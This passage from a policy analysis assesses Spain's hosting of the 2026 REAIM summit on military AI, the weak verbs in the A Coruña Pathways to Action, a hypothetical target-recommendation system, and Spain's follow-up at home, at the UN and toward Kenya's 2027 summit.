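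The United States is not known to have explained its decision publicly. Jin attributed it to a wish to protect the US technological lead and to write rules only with allies. Horowitz and Kahn saw it as part of a wider withdrawal from leadership on such questions under President Trump. They also noted that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul, which suggests that both governments had lost interest before the final text was ready.

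### How much of this was Spain's doing

China and the United States were the most prominent countries not to endorse the text, and Spain can hardly be blamed for either decision. China had already declined to endorse the previous text, when another country was the host, and the American change in policy affected far more than REAIM. The storm was embarrassing, but it cannot explain the low number of endorsements either, because governments could still endorse the text after the summit, and ten did.

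The delay, so far unexplained, is harder to excuse. A summit in the autumn of 2025 would have come before the worst of the dispute over Greenland, and perhaps a few more European states would have endorsed the text. It probably would not have brought in the United States, where Trump had been president since January. Spain also bears some responsibility for the discomfort that Afina described, because it had set out to obtain concrete measures. That was a reasonable choice after two texts of general principles, since a third might have attracted more endorsements but committed states to little.

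The Spanish government presented the summit as a success. In its closing press release, the foreign ministry highlighted Spain's leadership and said that Spain, with the Netherlands and South Korea, had become the centre of the world's biggest debate on military AI. The release did not mention how many states had endorsed the text, or that the United States and China had not. The defence ministry's magazine left out the same facts in its four-page account of the summit.

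Horowitz and Kahn offer some support for a favourable view, arguing that middle powers created REAIM and can continue it whether or not the United States and China take much part, by helping other countries use military AI safely. Spain kept the discussion going at a difficult time. But without much participation from the two countries that lead the world in AI, REAIM would have less influence over them.

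## What the A Coruña text asks for and what Spain has done since

The Pathways to Action turn some of the Call's general aims into tasks for a defence ministry, such as assessing a system's risks before deploying it and keeping records of how it behaves. That makes Spain's conduct easier to measure than under the Call alone. But verbs such as "consider" and "encourage" weaken several of the tasks, and it is hard to tell from public documents how many Spain has carried out.

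### The measures and their verbs

The A Coruña text is more specific than the Call but, in form, a weaker commitment. In the version REAIM published, the first six paragraphs cover the benefits and risks of military AI and the purpose of the summits. In paragraph 7, the endorsers "invite all stakeholders" to take a series of measures, and the later paragraphs finish that sentence by listing them. All the measures are therefore invitations, even those with firm verbs. In paragraph 6 of the Call, by contrast, the endorsers wrote what they themselves "will work to ensure".

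Paragraphs 8 to 12 are fairly general. They cover compliance with international law, a "responsible by design" approach that runs from planning to decommissioning, and the principle that states and individuals, rather than machines, bear responsibility. Paragraph 11 warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentions artificial superintelligence as a possibility. Most of the measures that go beyond the Call are in later paragraphs.

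| Paragraph | Measure | Main verb | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Assess legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and update the assessment | "Consider" | Whether to carry out an assessment at all |
| 15 | Build testing into policy, doctrine and procurement | "Promote" and "integrate" | When certification is "appropriate" |
| 16 | Review the legality of weapons, means and methods of warfare that use AI | "Conduct" | What counts as a means or method of warfare |
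| 18 | Keep audit trails and have a way to report incidents | "Maintain" | Who receives the reports |
| 20 | Set out clear chains of command | "Encourage" | Which measures to take so that investigators can establish responsibility |
| 21 | Name a national focal point | "Encourage" | The rank and powers of the post |
| 23 | Build confidence with other states | "Undertake", but "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate" | Almost everything |

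Despite its firm wording, paragraph 16 mainly confirms that AI falls under Spain's existing duty to review new weapons, set out in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Paragraph 18 probably adds more in practice, because an investigator with access can check whether a ministry keeps an audit trail. The public usually can't check this, since nobody has to publish anything.

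Paragraph 23 is the weakest of the seven, although its examples are sensible. States could share their methods for legal reviews, visit each other's research centres, or agree on how to communicate in a crisis before a system's mistake leads to escalation. But they would share information and allow visits only as far as national security permits, and they need only "consider" the crisis arrangements.

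The Spanish defence ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa, made some of these measures sound firmer than they are. Its summary listed "conducting risk assessments", "ensuring" clear chains of command and "designating a national focal point". The endorsers had only invited states to consider the first and encourage the other two. The softer wording may have been necessary to include these measures at all, since some governments were already uneasy about endorsing anything concrete.

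### A system that recommends targets

Suppose an army buys a decision support system that searches drone footage for enemy vehicles, ranks them as targets and shows the list to an artillery officer, who approves or rejects each strike.

Under paragraph 12, the software should support the officer's judgement and not replace it. How much the officer has to do depends on the situation, what the system does, and human factors such as training and fatigue. A critic could cite the paragraph against giving a tired officer only a few seconds for each target, but it sets no maximum workload or minimum time.

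Before the officer uses the software, the army should involve the relevant personnel in developing and testing it, and give operators and their commanders a structured period of training (paragraph 13). It should also consider a risk assessment (paragraph 14). A serious assessment would cover how often the software mistakes a farm truck for a military vehicle, and the army would repeat it before moving the system from open country to a city. The army should also make testing part of the purchase and link the system to the uses the army has tested it for (paragraph 15).

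The legal review in paragraph 16 may not cover software that only recommends targets, because lawyers disagree about whether such software is a weapon, means or method of warfare. An army that decided it is not could skip the review for a tool that strongly influences whom it attacks. Spain could review such systems anyway, but nothing in the text requires it.

Paragraph 17 is about protecting the data. An enemy might, for example, slip false images into the training set so that the software learns to ignore a certain type of vehicle.

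Paragraphs 18 to 20 matter most if a strike goes wrong. A good audit trail would show what the software recommended, what the officer saw and for how long. Under paragraph 19, the army should also adopt procedures that keep people accountable, some of which it can build into the software. For instance, the software could block approval until the officer has opened the original footage. A clear chain of command (paragraph 20) would establish in advance which mistakes the officer answers for, and which fall to the commander who deployed the system or the official who accepted it from the supplier.

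Dividing responsibility this way is difficult, and experts held a workshop on it the day before the summit. HCSS (2026), a research centre in The Hague that helped organise it, reports that participants used a RACI matrix. This management tool sets out who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed at each stage of a system's life.

This army would have had much less to do under the 2023 Call. Good data controls, a training course and a named officer accountable for the strike might have been enough, since the Call contains no testing procedure. After a mistaken strike, an investigator would have known whom to hold accountable but might have had no record of what went wrong.

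Even under the A Coruña text, the army could consider a risk assessment, decide it had no time for one, and still claim to have followed paragraph 14, though it would find it harder to explain why it had kept no records.

### What the Global Commission had recommended

The organisers could also draw on the work of the Global Commission of experts (GC REAIM). Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) made five core recommendations, and RSIS found only two of them in the Pathways. One is to base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law. The other is to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.

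The three missing recommendations were a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a central network of experts to help states build their knowledge and capabilities.

HCSS, which is also the commission's secretariat, was more positive and called the Pathways' reference to the report a "direct contribution" to international policy. That reference is in paragraph 4, where the endorsers "take note" of the report and its recommendations, which commits them to nothing. The RSIS count is a better measure of influence. More favourably, RSIS also found that the text generally follows the commission's three guiding principles, which concern international law, structured development and testing, and informed human agency.

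RSIS may be a little strict about the expert network. In paragraph 24, the endorsers promote regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contact points, which could serve some of the same purposes without a central body. RSIS itself thought states would be wary of new institutions because of their running costs. The missing dialogue mechanism is more awkward for Spain, which asked at the closing session for a permanent dialogue with the United Nations but presented a text without one.

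The nuclear recommendation had the least chance of success. According to RSIS, nuclear-armed states would not want any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. In 2025, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, about the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons. Some states might also have declined to endorse the A Coruña text if it had demanded a binding agreement. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, endorsed the text, which made no such demand.

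This is a good explanation for the lack of a binding agreement, but a less convincing one for why the Pathways do not mention nuclear weapons at all. Spain and its partners could have repeated the Blueprint's point about human control without asking anything new of the Blueprint's endorsers, including the United States. They had even scheduled a session on red lines for AI in nuclear command. Still, the omission doesn't withdraw the earlier principle, because the Pathways' endorsers described the text as building on the Blueprint.

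### What has changed in the defence ministry

Three weeks after the summit, BOE's *Real Decreto 150/2026, de 25 de febrero* (2026) restructured Spain's defence ministry and created two offices for finance and contracting. One handles large weapons programmes, and the other handles information technology contracts within CESTIC, the centre that leads the ministry's work on AI. The government said the change was needed because the ministry's programmes had grown in size and complexity, and it counted 79 major procurement and modernisation programmes.

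The decree does not mention AI, so it is not evidence that Spain was carrying out the Pathways. The new CESTIC office could still become important for paragraph 15 because it plans and manages software purchases. Its officials could write testing requirements into contracts for AI systems, though the decree does not require it.

It is also unclear whether Spain has named the focal point encouraged in paragraph 21. The obvious candidate is CESTIC's deputy directorate for information security and AI. Its head, Soraya Artiles, took part in a session in A Coruña and presented what Revista Española de Defensa called Spain's strategic plan to strengthen future capabilities, but the magazine did not describe her as the focal point.

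Her office could do part of a focal point's job without the title. The Pathways describe a focal point who helps coordinate the whole government, puts responsible practices into effect and works with other countries. A deputy directorate at CESTIC is well placed to put those practices into effect, at least within the defence ministry. Coordinating the whole government is harder from there, because Aleida Alcaide, the director general of AI at the digital ministry, leads Spain's civilian AI policy and its representation on AI in the European Union.

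Ignacio Talegón advised the foreign ministry on responsible military AI from April 2025 to February 2026 and worked on the drafts of the Pathways, according to the speakers' biographies for Isdefe's *II Conference on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. His advisory role ended in the same month that Spain presented the text, and it is unclear whether the ministry replaced him. He now coordinates a network of AI focal points at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

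There is also no clear sign that the ministry has finished the rules, the good-practice guide or the certification of AI systems that it was still working on in April 2025. One of the biographies, for Santiago de Andrés, an executive at a naval systems company, describes certification as part of a "real" bottleneck for military AI. The text is promotional, but it suggests that certification was still a problem for suppliers in September 2026.

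The evidence of work on military education is firmer. Amaya Gil-Albarova, the deputy director of the defence university centre in Zaragoza, coordinated a group that drafted a policy on the development and ethical use of AI for the ministry's directorate for recruitment and military education. She had earlier developed guidelines for using AI in teaching at her centre and at the army's General Military Academy. This work could help officers understand AI before they have to rely on it, as both the Call and the Pathways recommend, but a policy on AI in education does not cover how an artillery officer should check a recommended target.

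Parliament is unlikely to use the national AI bill to set AI rules for the armed forces. The government drafted the bill to apply the EU's AI Act, including its military exemption, so those rules would have to come mainly from the defence ministry.

### The Soria conference

The Spanish Ministry of Defence planned to keep discussing military AI with companies and universities. In August 2026, it announced a conference in Soria for 22 and 23 September (Spanish Ministry of Defence, 2026, *El Ministerio de Defensa celebrará en Soria la II Jornada*). The first conference was in Jaén in November 2025.

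The event page published by Isdefe, a defence engineering company, lists four aims: a permanent channel between the ministry and Spanish technology companies, more Spanish-made AI, a bigger role for universities and think tanks, and a stronger position for Spain in the "REAIM NEXUS framework". The page contains no explanation of that framework, and the name does not appear in the Pathways.

Most of the listed speakers came from the armed forces, public bodies, universities and companies, including Airbus, Indra, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. The list included Talegón, Alcaide and a NATO official who works on AI policy. Organisations and companies could also register to present their own projects in fields such as assisted decision-making and the simulation of operations. In principle, this is the kind of contact with developers and users that paragraph 11 of the Call describes, and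 it fits paragraph 26 of the Pathways, on engaging with national industry.

All of this comes from pages written before the event. There seems to be no public account of what the speakers said in Soria or whether the ministry decided anything there. The published programme is good evidence of what the ministry intended, but it can't show that the conference changed how the armed forces buy or use AI.

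### The United Nations and the fourth summit

Spain had asked for the summit's conclusions to be brought into the UN's debates. The first good opportunity came soon after the summit, at a three-day informal exchange on military AI in Geneva, which the General Assembly had called for in resolution 80/58 of 2025. RSIS expected the exchange to help revive some of the momentum that REAIM had lost.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, scheduled its own conference on AI, security and ethics for 18 and 19 June, alongside the exchange (UNIDIR, 2026). Its director, Robin Geiss, had told the A Coruña summit that REAIM was at an inflection point. The institute argued that, as UN processes grew, governments needed to make their efforts on military AI fit together. Spain's request for a link between REAIM and the UN was a reasonable response to that problem.

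The UN discussions took place, and in late July *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treated them as a new forum for governing military AI. But it is unclear what Spain contributed to them or to the General Assembly's autumn session, or whether it presented the Pathways at either. The request is the only documented step so far. A Spanish statement, a working paper or a reference to A Coruña in a new resolution would show that Spain had followed it up.

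When RSIS wrote about the summit in February, it did not know whether there would be another, although paragraph 28 of the Pathways already contained an appeal to "upcoming REAIM hosts". In June, Kenya announced in Geneva that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027 (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*). Kenya's Ministry of Defence (2026) has since reported on its preparations in *Ministry of Defence Steps Up Preparation for REAIM 2027 Summit*.

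Kenya had already hosted REAIM's regional consultations for Africa in 2024 and 2025, according to UNIDIR. Its defence minister, Soipan Tuya, met Geiss and Robles in A Coruña. No public source suggests that Spain helped choose Kenya, though as the outgoing host it may well have been involved.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said the Nairobi summit would focus on practical implementation, including training and the readiness of institutions. Spain had set much the same goal for A Coruña. Other governments could use the Nairobi summit to ask Spain which of the Pathways measures it has put into practice.
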